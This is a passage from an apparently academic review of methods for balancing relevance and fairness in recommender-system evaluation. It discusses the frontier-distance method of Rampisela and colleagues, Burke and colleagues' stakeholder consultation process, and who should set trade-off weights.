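At α = 0.5, the reference point is the middle of the frontier. Averaging the two scores is simpler, but the score that varies more then largely determines the ranking. Suppose three systems have relevance scores of 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92 and fairness scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their averages are 0.52, 0.565 and 0.61, which rank the systems in the same order as fairness alone.

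Rampisela and colleagues tested 16 combinations of recommenders and re-rankers on six datasets, using 12 pairs of measures. The system closest to the middle of the frontier was never the most relevant one, and was the fairest only about half the time. Averaging the scores instead led to a different choice of best system in 29% of cases, and in 44% for relevance measures that depend on the order of the list, such as NDCG.

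On two datasets, one of jokes and one of short videos, the frontier came close to perfect scores for both relevance and fairness on most measures. A real platform might not be able to match this, because the frontier is calculated using data on what people later chose, which no recommender has. Consumers in these datasets also had few relevant items, so many places in their lists could go to neglected items without reducing measured relevance.

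Rampisela and colleagues tested the method further in their 2026 robustness study. They first checked whether it found the true frontier. They could not do this for a full dataset, because there are 17 trillion ways to choose ten of 100 jokes for just one person. Instead, they used 100 small samples from each dataset, with up to five consumers, up to five items and lists of three. On every dataset, the method found exactly the right frontier for at least 93% of the samples. The few errors were mostly small, but results from such small samples are weak evidence of accuracy with thousands of items.

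Another test used artificial recommendations with relevance ranging from the maximum down to zero. Averaging and frontier distance gave different best systems in 74% of cases, because the average was again influenced more by whichever score varied more.

The choice of distance turned out to matter a great deal. Let the reference point have relevance R and fairness F, and suppose a system with scores r and f does no better than it on either. If one adds up the two gaps instead of using straight-line distance,

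(R − r) + (F − f) = (R + F) − (r + f)

The first bracket is the same for every system, so the frontier doesn't affect the ranking, which is identical to ranking by the average. The method's advantage over averaging therefore depends on squaring the gaps, which penalises a system more for one large gap than for two moderate ones. Whether that is the right way to treat imbalance is a value judgement that the data cannot settle.

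When the frontier was short or all systems had similar relevance, the weight α had little effect and fairness largely determined the ranking. Rampisela and colleagues recommend trying many values of α and choosing one at which the combined ranking agrees about equally with the relevance ranking and the fairness ranking. This makes the evaluation statistically balanced, but gives no reason to think that consumers or producers would want that balance.

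Using only six points on the frontier cut the method's running time on the largest dataset from 76 minutes to 2.5 and hardly changed the ranking of systems. However, the method leaves out fairness to consumers.

### Who should set the weights?

Every rule needs someone to choose the units, the zero point, the measures or the weight. Burke and colleagues argue that the people affected should help make these choices. Besides consumers and producers, these people include songwriters, who earn royalties when someone else's recording of their song is played, children, who read the books that a recommender suggests to their teacher, and regulators, who enforce laws against discrimination.

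In their process, researchers first interview or survey members of each group about what they want, until new participants stop raising new concerns. Researchers then turn these concerns into measures and ask members of each group whether the measures distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. This could catch a measure that satisfies researchers but misses what matters to producers, such as one that counts exposure to people who skip an artist's songs.

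Burke and colleagues describe several ways to combine the measures. Experts can set weights directly, or turn some measures into minimum requirements and compare only the systems that meet them. They can also compare pairs of systems and say which they prefer overall, and a model can infer their priorities from the answers. Sometimes a platform may not need a combined score and can report each measure separately. Burke and colleagues also want to know how results vary within each group.

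Burke and colleagues cite research in which practitioners said they had little freedom to consult widely, even when they thought it would be valuable. Through consultation, producers may also learn exactly how a platform measures success and misrepresent their items to gain exposure. The paper's examples are hypothetical, so they do not show that consultation leads to a different or better choice.

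The papers on adjustable models mostly assume that the platform will choose the trade-off. Ge and colleagues want decision-makers to set preferences according to "their current business needs", and Tomita and Yokoyama leave the balance between matches and envy to platform operators. There are good reasons to let the platform choose. It can see how a change affects both sides, test it on live traffic and reverse it quickly if people leave. It also bears the consequences of mistakes, and may have to change the setting too often to hold a consultation each time.

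But the platform has its own interests. A shop that earns money from sponsored clicks may prefer a trade-off that suits neither shoppers nor most sellers, and people who depend on a dominant platform cannot easily leave. Consumers, producers and regulators could therefore help set a minimum acceptable outcome for each group, leaving the platform to choose freely among the systems that meet all of these minimums. MoRec's controller already does something similar for accuracy by steering training towards a target that engineers set.

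Showing people outcomes would be a better way to consult them than asking for weights, since equal weights in MoFIR barely reduce recommendation quality for consumers on one dataset but halve it on another. A model with adjustable preferences makes this possible. For example, a music service could play listeners the playlists that five settings produce, show artists how many new listeners each setting would bring them, and ask both groups which settings they would accept.
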